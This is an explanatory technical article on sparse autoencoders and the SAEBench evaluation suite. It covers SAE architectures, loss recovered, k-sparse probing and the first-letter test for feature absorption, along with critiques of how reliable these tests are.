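# Benchmark Suites for Sparse Autoencoders: SAEBench, Its Tests and Their Reliability

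## What a sparse autoencoder is and what SAEBench measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal activity of a language model and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a profession or a programming language. Nobody has a list of the correct directions to compare against, so SAEBench scores an SAE indirectly, using eight tests for properties that a good one should have.

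The suite went online as a beta in December 2024, on the project page of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), *SAEBench*. The full paper, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), *SAEBench*, appeared in July 2025 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. (Its published abstract gives eight metrics and seven SAE architectures, which matches what the paper lists. The preprint's abstract reverses the two numbers.) By May 2026 the suite was so widely used that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, called it the de facto standard. That paper is an audit of SAEBench, and Chanin is also one of SAEBench's authors.

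### From activations to latents

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation vector that an SAE takes as input. Most SAEBench results come from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 26 layers and a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token.

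Reading those numbers one at a time reveals little, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, given in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model stores far more concepts than its vector has dimensions, each as a direction in the space. The directions cannot all be at right angles, but they interfere little because only a few concepts are active on any one input. If that is right, recovering the concepts means finding a large set of directions of which only a few are needed at a time. The paper adds that such a decomposition would be worth having even if some of the model's computation did not fit the hypothesis.

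The basic SAE does this with two matrices. For an activation vector $x$,

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D .$$

The encoder, on the left, takes the dot product of $x$ with each row of $W_E$, adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). The decoder, on the right, multiplies each non-zero entry of $h$ by the matching column of $W_D$ and sums the results to give the reconstruction, $\hat{x}$. One entry of $h$ together with its column is called a latent. Each latent has an activation value that changes from token to token and a fixed decoder direction. The number of latents is the SAE's width. SAEBench uses widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, so its widest SAEs have about 28 latents for every number in Gemma-2-2B's vector. Many papers call latents "features", but it helps to keep that word for whatever the model itself represents, because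 it is uncertain whether the two coincide.

Training minimises a loss with two terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activation values, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the standard recipe keeps the decoder columns at length one.

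### L0 and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Most published work uses SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200. SAEBench trains SAEs with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640.

Loss recovered measures reconstruction by its effect on the language model. The experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the activation $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at the chosen layer, lets the remaining layers run, and records how well the model still predicts the next token. With $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ for the loss with the SAE spliced in, and $H_0$ for the loss when zeros replace the whole activation vector, the score is

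$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} .$$

Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 with its original activations, 12.0 with zeros in their place, and 2.3 with the SAE's reconstruction. The score is then $(2.3 - 12.0)/(2.0 - 12.0) = 0.97$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

The score of 0.97 makes the SAE look better than it is. Zero on this scale is the model's performance with the whole residual stream replaced by zeros, which is so poor that almost any reasonable SAE scores near the top. In the example, an SAE that did twice the damage, with a loss of 2.6, would still score 0.94. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their SAE of 16 million latents on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only about as well as a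 model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They preferred to report the compute figure. SAEBench kept the older score, so small differences near the top of its scale deserve more attention than their size suggests.

### Seven ways to make an SAE sparse

The seven architectures in SAEBench share the decoder above but differ in how they keep most latents at zero. One also arranges its latents differently.

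The ReLU SAE is the basic design, and its sparsity comes entirely from the L1 penalty. This penalty depends on the size of each activation as well as on whether it is nonzero, so it biases activations downwards, an effect known as shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues give an example with one latent, where the correct activation is 1 and $\lambda$ is 1. The loss is $(1-h)^2 + h$, which is lowest at $h = 1/2$, so the SAE outputs half the correct value even though $h = 1$ would give a perfect reconstruction.

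Much of the later work tries to remove that bias. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) introduced p-annealing, which leaves the network unchanged but changes the penalty to $\lambda \sum_i h_i^p$. At $p = 1$ this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ falls towards 0, every active latent adds nearly the same amount to the penalty whatever its size, so the penalty approaches a count of the active latents. Training is liable to get stuck in poor solutions when $p$ is small, so the method starts at $p = 1$ and later lowers it to 0.2, adjusting $\lambda$ to keep the penalty's overall strength from changing abruptly.

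A Gated SAE's encoder has two paths. One determines which latents are on, and the other estimates how strongly they activate. The L1 penalty applies only to the on/off path, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes. Because the on/off threshold provides no useful gradient, the training loss also includes the error in reconstructing $x$ from that path's pre-threshold values alone.

JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$, set encoder outputs below it to zero, and leave those above it unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains them with a direct penalty on L0, the number of nonzero latents. Because L0 is a count, its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero almost everywhere, so the paper substitutes an estimate based on encoder outputs close to the threshold. A trained Gated SAE whose two paths share weights computes the same kind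 of function as a JumpReLU SAE, so the two differ mainly in how they are trained.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, zeroes the rest, and trains on reconstruction error, so the experimenter sets L0 in advance instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it. An auxiliary loss trains latents that have stopped firing to reconstruct part of the remaining error, which brings many of them back into use.

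A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of latents, although some tokens carry more information than others. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number of latents can vary by token. In the paper's trained SAEs, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Ranking across a batch makes no sense when the SAE is used on one text, so a single threshold estimated during training replaces it. BatchTopK remains in use, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains all its SAEs with it.

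The Matryoshka SAE, named after the nesting dolls, is the odd one out. It imposes an order on the latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths and require each prefix of the latents to reconstruct the input alone:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \bigl\lVert x - (W_D^{(1:m)} h_{1:m} + b_D) \bigr\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

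Here $h_{1:m}$ is the first $m$ latents, $W_D^{(1:m)}$ holds their decoder columns, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the same auxiliary term as in TopK. For a width of 65,536, the prefixes contain 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents are used in all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 in only one, so the early latents have to be broadly useful, while the late ones can specialise.

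In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not fire on "Lily", because a separate Lily latent fired instead. The nesting in a Matryoshka SAE discourages such gaps, because any prefix that contains the general latent but not the Lily one would reconstruct "Lily" badly, which raises the training loss. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. The version in SAEBench uses BatchTopK to enforce sparsity, a choice separate from the nesting.

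### Why sparse and accurate is not enough

The designers of all these architectures except the Matryoshka SAE argued for them mainly by plotting reconstruction quality against L0, where a higher curve meant a better SAE. Karvonen and colleagues regard that plot as necessary but not sufficient, and give an extreme case to show why. An SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1 could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector, pointing exactly at it. Its reconstruction would be perfect and its sparsity the best possible, but it would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from it about how the model organises anything. Gao and colleagues had made the same observation in a footnote a year earlier.

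Training pushes SAEs of ordinary width in the same direction as an infinitely wide one. If a model represents colour and shape separately, an SAE that reflects this structure uses two latents, "red" and "triangle", for a red triangle. A wide enough SAE can instead learn a single "red triangle" latent, which lowers L0 without worsening reconstruction but loses the structure the researcher wanted. The missing activation on "Lily" has the same cause. It is an example of feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one already covers the input. In both cases the SAE scores better on the usual plot even though its latents are worse.

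Accuracy without sparsity is equally uninformative. SAEBench includes a baseline from principal component analysis, a standard method that re-expresses data along its main axes of variation, and treats each axis as a latent. This baseline reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is close to the full length of the activation vector.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that an SAE's latents can't be compared with the model's true features, because finding those features is the reason for training an SAE. They instead chose one narrow task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They used labels for the names and their order to build a supervised dictionary of directions, against which SAEs could be measured. The comparison is good for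 that task, but each new task needs someone who already understands it well enough to supply the labels.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tested SAEs on models trained on chess and Othello games, where a program can list facts about the board such as "there is a knight on F3". They found the latent that best detected each fact and averaged the detection scores. The listed facts are close to a ground truth, though researchers still choose which ones to list, and the method does not carry over to models of ordinary language. Gao and colleagues evaluated SAEs on language models with four measures: the loss after splicing in the SAE, how well single latents predicted the labels in 61 classification datasets, whether simple word patterns could explain when a latent fires, and how concentrated the effects of removing a latent were. Each of these evaluations measured something that the usual plot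 misses, but none had become standard, and most new architectures were still judged by reconstruction at a given L0.

### The eight tests

SAEBench collects tests of this kind, adapts some and adds two new ones. Karvonen and colleagues group them under four capabilities: concept detection (whether individual latents match meaningful concepts), interpretability (whether a latent makes sense to a reader), reconstruction (whether the model behaves as before), and feature disentanglement (whether separate concepts are in separate latents). Several tests use a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations or latents. Several ablate latents, which means setting them to zero to see what changes.

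| Capability | Test | What it checks | Minutes per SAE | Minutes of setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Whether a handful of latents is enough to classify a labelled concept | 3 | 15 |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How far specific latents have taken over from a general one | 26 | 33 |
| Interpretability | Autointerp | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when it fires | 9 | 0 |
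| Reconstruction | L0 and loss recovered | How sparse the SAE is and how well the model predicts with it in place | 9 | 0 |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating latents repairs a probe trained on biased data | 6 | 22 |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one class's latents harms only that class's probe | 2 | 5 |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity and spares the others | 45 | 45 |
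| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes one area of knowledge and little else | 10 | 33 |

The times are for an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, running on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. They total 110 minutes per SAE, plus 152 minutes of setup that later SAEs can reuse. The paper's text gives 65 and 107 minutes, which are the table's totals without RAVEL's 45 minutes for each, so that sentence was probably written before RAVEL was added. Running six SAEs of different sparsity through all the tests therefore takes about thirteen and a half hours. The current software package, SAE Bench, has since gained a second version of sparse probing, sae-probes, which adds 5 minutes per SAE and 25 minutes of setup.

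Five requirements guided the design. The tests should cover a broad range of behaviour, and the framework should make it easy to add new ones. The tests should take no more than one to two hours per SAE, a limit the 110-minute runtime just meets. A single script should run them all. The results should be deterministic, so that two groups comparing architectures get the same numbers. Code that repeats a score exactly under a fixed random seed can still give a different score under another seed, and Chanin later reran the tests with new seeds to see how much the scores changed.

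For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues also trained more than 200 SAEs of the seven types on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. They trained each SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so a difference in score has a fair chance of coming from the architecture. Anyone with a new design can add to the collection cheaply. In a comment on the forum post announcing the suite (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024), Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on 200 million tokens costs about one dollar.

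The tests examine less of an SAE than their number suggests. Sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP all need labelled concepts, and the labels cover only professions, product categories, languages, first letters of words and a few other things. Most of the latents in a wide SAE have no bearing on any of these. Autointerp needs no labels, but it samples only 1,000 latents, under 2% of a 65,000-latent SAE. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge the limit on labelled concepts and attribute some of the noise in the scores to their small number. They call the older measures of sparsity and reconstruction "proxies". Chanin applies the term to the newer tests as well, which seems fairer because the true features are inaccessible, so a high SCR score is also indirect evidence.

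### Why there is no overall score

SAEBench reports the result of each test separately instead of combining them into one score. Karvonen and colleagues argue that people want different things from an SAE, such as interpretability for someone reading latents by hand and accurate reconstruction for someone splicing the SAE into a running model. The tests also differ in scale and in how noisy they are. Any total would need arbitrary weights and would hide the trade-offs the suite is meant to expose.

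The argument looks right, and the effect of sparsity strengthens it. Many of the scores change with L0, but not all in the same direction, so an average would partly reward choosing an L0 that suited its weights. SAEBench recommends training each new design at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside identically trained baselines, and comparing the whole curves.

However, SAEBench reports eight sets of curves with no total score or rule for weighing them, so a new architecture has a good chance of coming out ahead on at least one, and its designers can put that result first. Chanin describes the field advancing through small comparisons of this sort, with later work building on whichever variant won. Whether this produces progress depends on each test's ability to distinguish a better SAE from a worse one.

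## K-sparse probing as a test of single latents

K-sparse probing tests whether an SAE represents a concept, such as "this biography is about a nurse", in one latent or at most a few, as it should if it decomposes the model's activations well. The experimenter takes texts that people have already sorted into two classes, trains a simple classifier on only k of the SAE's latents, and measures how often it classifies new texts correctly. If one latent is enough for high accuracy, the SAE has learned the concept, or something that closely tracks it, without being trained on the labels.

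### The procedure

In SAEBench the test has five steps:

1. Cut each text to 128 tokens, run the language model on it, and pass the activation vector at every token through the SAE's encoder. Ignore padding and the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends, because some SAEs never trained on them.
2. Average each latent's activation over the remaining tokens, so that every text has one number per latent.
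3. Compare the two classes of training texts and keep the k latents whose averages differ most between them.
4. Train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those k numbers.
5. Measure its accuracy on held-out texts.

Write $\bar h_{t,i}$ for the average activation of latent $i$ on text $t$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ for the positive and negative training texts. Step 3 ranks the latents by

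$$d_i = \left| \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{t \in T_1} \bar h_{t,i} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{t \in T_0} \bar h_{t,i} \right| ,$$

and step 4 fits the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ in

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i \, \bar h_{t,i}\Bigr),$$

where $S$ is the set of k chosen latents and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The task is to separate nurses' biographies from those of other people. On a text of five tokens, a latent with activations 0, 0, 3, 0 and 2 has an average of 1. Over all the training texts, three of the latents have these averages:

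| Latent (invented) | Nurses' texts | Other texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 the test keeps A. With k = 2 it adds C, because a latent that is less active on texts about nurses is also informative. Suppose the regression on A alone predicts "nurse" whenever A's average exceeds 0.5, and the held-out set has 500 texts about nurses and 500 others. If A's average exceeds 0.5 on 400 of the nurse texts and 50 of the others, the probe classifies 400 + 450 of the 1,000 texts correctly, an accuracy of 0.85.

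A wider SAE might split latent A into one latent for hospital nurses and another for school nurses. If the hospital latent exceeds its threshold on 250 nurses' texts and 25 others, the accuracy at k = 1 falls to (250 + 475)/1,000, or 0.725. At k = 2 the probe can use both latents and may get back to 0.85. Splitting therefore lowers the score at k = 1 but has little effect at k = 5. Karvonen and colleagues report k of 1, 2 and 5 and concentrate on 1 because a person reading latents would like one per concept, though they accept that a model may spread some concepts over several latents.

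### Tasks and baselines in SAEBench

SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets: professions in short biographies, product category and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of GitHub files, and the topic of news articles. Each task sets one class against the rest, with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The test skips the first 150 characters of GitHub files, a rough way to avoid licence headers. Karvonen and colleagues averaged each latent over the tokens, which gave slightly higher accuracy than taking its maximum. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new SAE design, reuses the whole setup, including the 35 tasks and the 150 skipped characters.

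The main baseline runs the same procedure on the raw residual stream, using k of its 2,304 numbers instead of k latents. It scores 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and every SAE in the suite does significantly better. Chanin tested a 65,000-latent SAE from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection on the same layer and got an average accuracy of 0.722 at k = 1 and 0.852 at k = 5. The task is much easier for a probe that reads the entire residual stream, which Karvonen and colleagues found to be 94% accurate on a different model, Pythia-1B.

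SAEs score well above the 0.65 baseline, but Karvonen and colleagues found little difference between architectures, widths and sparsities. The gap between SAEs and the other baseline, principal component analysis, grows substantially as k rises from 1 to 5. They take this as a hint that SAEs are especially good at concepts that need several latents.

### From neurons to latents

Before k-sparse probing was used on SAEs, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to individual neurons in the feed-forward layers of seven Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 labelled properties of text. Finding the best k neurons out of thousands is computationally hard in general, so they solved the problem exactly for small k and otherwise used quick rankings, including the difference in means that SAEBench later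 adopted.

One neuron they found responds to French. Setting it to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, zeroing a single such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. This follow-up mattered to them because they did not think a probing score alone supported strong conclusions, but SAEBench's version of the test measures only the probing score.

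Gurnee and colleagues chose feed-forward neurons because each neuron passes through its own nonlinearity, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to align with single neurons. The residual stream's coordinates are no more special than any other set of axes, so there is no reason to expect a concept to align with one of them. This makes 0.65 a low bar for an SAE, which only has to find better axes than an essentially arbitrary set.

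Gao and colleagues brought the test to SAEs a year later, with a different way of choosing the latent. They trained a separate one-latent probe on every latent in the SAE and kept the best result for each of their 61 datasets:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b} \; -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\, y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log\bigl(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\bigr) \bigr] .$$

Here $y$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $z_i$ is the latent's value before the TopK step sets most latents to zero. The expression is the probe's prediction loss, so lower is better. Trying every latent avoids a weakness of the ranking in step 3, which ignores how much a latent varies within a class. A latent that hovers around 50 and differs by 1 between the classes outranks one that goes cleanly from 0 to 0.9, even if the second is the better detector.

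TopK SAEs generally beat ReLU SAEs, and both beat residual-stream coordinates by a wide margin. On GPT-4, the score improved throughout the SAE's training, even though that training used no labels. But Gao and colleagues wrote that the metric "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". They also called it quite noisy and thought that more and better tasks would reduce the noise. SAEBench then used 35 tasks, compared with their 61. Karvonen and colleagues quote the remark about noise when they report their own narrow range of scores.

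### Do SAE latents make better probes?

Researchers also train probes for practical uses, such as detecting deception or toxic text from a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs help with such tasks. They had a plausible reason to expect SAEs to help when labels are few or unreliable, because a classifier restricted to meaningful units should have fewer ways to go wrong than one that can use every coordinate.

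They collected 113 binary datasets, with prompts from 5 to 1,024 tokens long. The tasks include identifying front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences, logical entailment, spam and hate speech. Thirty of the datasets come from Gurnee and colleagues, including 21 about two-word phrases such as "living room". Most of the experiments use layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt, and latents are again chosen by difference in means. The score is AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

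A preliminary sweep showed that an SAE's width barely mattered, while a higher L0 and a larger k both helped. The main experiments therefore used settings that favoured the SAEs, with the highest L0 available at each of three widths (16,000, 131,000 and a million latents) and k set to 16 and 128.

Kantamneni and colleagues applied five ordinary baseline methods to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. To compare fairly, they imagined a practitioner who picks the available method with the best validation score and uses it on the test set. They ran this selection, which they called the "quiver of arrows", with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

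| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Selected on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC slightly lower with them available |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No better on average than logistic regression |
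| Covariate shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Often generalised worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and could not be used to choose a method. In the harder conditions, the selection procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but using them did not raise the average. With very few examples, those picks mean little, because several methods had perfect validation scores and the tie-break favoured the SAE. A shorter replication on Llama-3.1-8B, without covariate shift, also found no average gain, though SAE probes did well on a few datasets.

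One latent used to detect the phrase "living room" illustrates the cause of the covariate-shift result. Its AUC was 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on the same prompts in French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. It was closer to a latent for the English words than to one for living rooms. Discarding latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task helped on two of three tasks, but the gains of 0.024 and 0.052 were far smaller than the loss from the shift.

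Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's maximum over all the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried that as well. SAE probes reading the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets, and with the maximum over tokens this rose to 19.6%. Then they gave the baseline a comparable upgrade, a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the figure fell to 8.7%. (They describe the sample as 60 datasets, but their table of results lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. The whole episode concerns a handful of datasets.)

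SAE probes did better than logistic regression in one part of the study, which used CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. One latent's predictions often differed from the CoLA labels, and many of those labels were wrong. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" is marked as grammatical. The majority vote of three large language models differed from the label for 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression also revealed the labelling errors. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent SAE probe, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. One would expect this if a single latent has little capacity to learn the wrong labels.

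The two lead authors were more hopeful at first. Posting on a forum as Subhash and Josh, they argued that probing might be a real use for SAEs, then added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative". In the comments on their later post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a reader objected to the use of a single layer, arguing that if the model represents a concept sparsely at some other layer, a k-sparse probe performs badly, while a dense probe can still combine many weak signals. Another participant agreed in principle but doubted that it would change much. The objection has some force, since the team chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there.

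### What sae-probes took from this work

The 113 datasets have since become a benchmark for SAEs. *SAE Probes Benchmark* repackages the paper's code to run on any SAE in a common format, and SAEBench now offers it as sae-probes alongside the original test.

| | Original sparse probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35, from 5 datasets | 113 datasets |
| Training texts per task | 4,000 | Up to 1,024 |
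| Maximum text length | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What the probe reads | Average over tokens | Last token |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with a tuned L1 penalty |
| k | 1, 2 and 5 | 1 and 16 in the package's example |

The L1 penalty discourages large weights and can push the weight of an unhelpful latent to zero. The paper's code tries ten penalty strengths and keeps the one with the best validation score. Training sets usually have more than 128 examples, and the code then uses a single split, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for validation. For smaller sets, it uses cross-validation with several splits.

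The package also includes the scarce-data and imbalance conditions and can run baseline probes, but the standard condition is the recommended one for comparing SAEs. The package has no settings for label noise or covariate shift. The lack of covariate shift is unfortunate, because that condition exposed the "living room" latent.

Chanin rates sae-probes the most reliable of the SAEBench tests in the audit and attributes this to its larger set of datasets and tuned penalty. The datasets probably matter more at k = 1, where the penalty has only one weight to act on. But the count of 113 datasets overstates their variety. Besides the 21 two-word phrases, the list has three tasks on US time zones and three on cancer types. An SAE that does well on one task in such a group will tend to do well on the others.

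### Usefulness and ranking are separate questions

Kantamneni and colleagues' results concern whether SAEs are useful for probing. That depends on how an SAE's probes compare with the best alternative, which may use every coordinate of the activation vector. The results don't show whether sparse probing is a good benchmark for ranking SAEs, because a good ranking only requires that the better of two SAEs get the higher score, regardless of how ordinary probes perform.

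Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage over logistic regression on raw activations. A perfect SAE could then lose to this baseline and still be the best SAE. Karvonen and colleagues keep sparse probing in the suite as a diagnostic test, while acknowledging that baselines outperform SAEs on several of their tasks.

For practical use, probes worked best with a k of 128 and a high L0. A high score at those settings mostly shows that an SAE preserves information somewhere among its latents, which the raw activations do better. Testing whether single latents match single concepts requires a small k, even though the probe then performs worse.

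Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs on the 113 datasets. Newer designs tended to score slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. The scores alone can't show whether two years of new designs did little to isolate concepts or the test is too insensitive to detect their improvements.

### What the test cannot see

Sparse probing uses the encoder but not the decoder. Shuffling the decoder's columns so that every latent wrote the wrong direction back into the model would not change the score. Chanin adds that the test does not penalise a latent for firing too often, because the probe learns its own threshold. In the invented example, latent A could fire weakly on every biography in the dataset. The accuracy would still be 0.85 as long as this pushed no further texts past the 0.5 mark, but the latent would be much harder to interpret from its activations.

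K-sparse probing can only test latents against labelled concepts. At k = 1 each task tests one latent, so the 35 tasks cover at most 35 latents, about 0.05% of an SAE with 65,000. With 113 tasks, the share is still under 0.2%.

Even for those few, a high score shows that a latent separates two sets of texts, which may differ in more than the label. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians, where a neuron for people in general will score well if the negative examples are random words, and a neuron for anything political will score well if they are the names of other people. Kantamneni and colleagues found this problem in practice. One latent separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, mainly by firing on punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. Another latent identified news topics with AUCs of about 0.99, apparently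 from the length of the text. SAEBench uses the same news dataset but averages over at most 128 tokens, so text length may not be as informative there.

Averaging over tokens hides further differences. A latent for French nouns and a latent for French verbs both have high averages on French text, so either can look like a latent for French. When accuracy is low at k = 1 and high at k = 3, the SAE may have split one concept across three latents, or the label may describe a combination of three concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. A model with those three neurons can represent a living female footballer without a fourth. Similarly, a low score at k = 1 on the label "living female footballer" would not be a fault in an SAE.

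Small gaps in a latent's coverage have little effect on the probe's accuracy. If half the test texts are about nurses, a latent that misses 5% of those texts lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The accuracy is the same whether the missed texts are scattered at random or are all the biographies that mention midwifery, where a midwife latent fires instead.

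## Measuring feature absorption with first letters

SAEBench tests separately for feature absorption, which leaves systematic gaps of the kind that sparse probing barely detects. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. One latent in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B fires on tokens that start with S, reliably enough that anyone browsing its activations would take it for an S detector, but it does not fire on the token "short". Another latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead, and its decoder direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction. As with "Lily" in the children's stories, the SAE uses one latent where it would otherwise need two.

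A short calculation shows why training leads to this. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles, with $f_2$ never present without $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues consider two latents with encoder rows $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, and decoder columns $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$. Absorption is absent at $\delta = 0$ and complete at $\delta = 1$. On "short" the input is $f_1 + f_2$, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the output is

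$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 ,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. The average L1 penalty is proportional to $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$, where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only $f_1$ is. If these are 5% and 20%, full absorption cuts the sum from 0.30 to 0.25 at no cost in accuracy. A BatchTopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained one on artificial data. There, absorption frees a place among the active latents for something else.

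### From a letter probe to a score

SAEBench uses tokens from the language model's vocabulary that contain only English letters, with an optional leading space. It trains on 80% of these tokens and tests on the other 20%. For each letter, it trains a logistic-regression probe on the residual stream and treats the probe's direction, scaled to unit length, as the feature's true direction.

Next, the test uses k-sparse probing to find the letter's main latents. The best single latent always counts as one. The test then raises k one step at a time, up to 10, and adds the new latent if F1 rises by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of the letter's tokens that it finds. This step allows for ordinary splitting. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for lowercase l and another for capital L. Going from one latent to two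 raised F1 by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. Both latents are easy to understand, and the test counts both as main latents.

The scoring uses only test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, because a latent can hardly be blamed for missing what the probe also misses. A latent $i$ with activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\, d_i \cdot p$ along the probe direction $p$. For one token with residual-stream activation $x$, let

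$$M = \sum_{i \in S_{\text{main}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad A = \sum_{i \in S_{\text{abs}}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p, \qquad R = x \cdot p .$$

$S_{\text{main}}$ is the set of main latents, and $S_{\text{abs}}$ contains other latents with a positive projection. If the main latents fall short of the full projection ($M < R$) and the others supply at least a minimum share of it ($A/R \ge \tau$), then

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M} .$$

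Otherwise the token scores 0. The final score is the average over all tokens the probe got right, and Karvonen and colleagues report 1 minus this average so that higher is better.

Suppose that on a token starting with S, the full projection is 4.2, the main latents contribute 3 and the absorbing latents contribute 1. The absorption is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, which is reported as 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. On "short", the main latents contribute nothing, so the absorption is 1. If 100 test tokens include two like "short", eight with an absorption of 0.25 and ninety with an absorption of 0, the average absorption is 0.04 and the reported score is 0.96.

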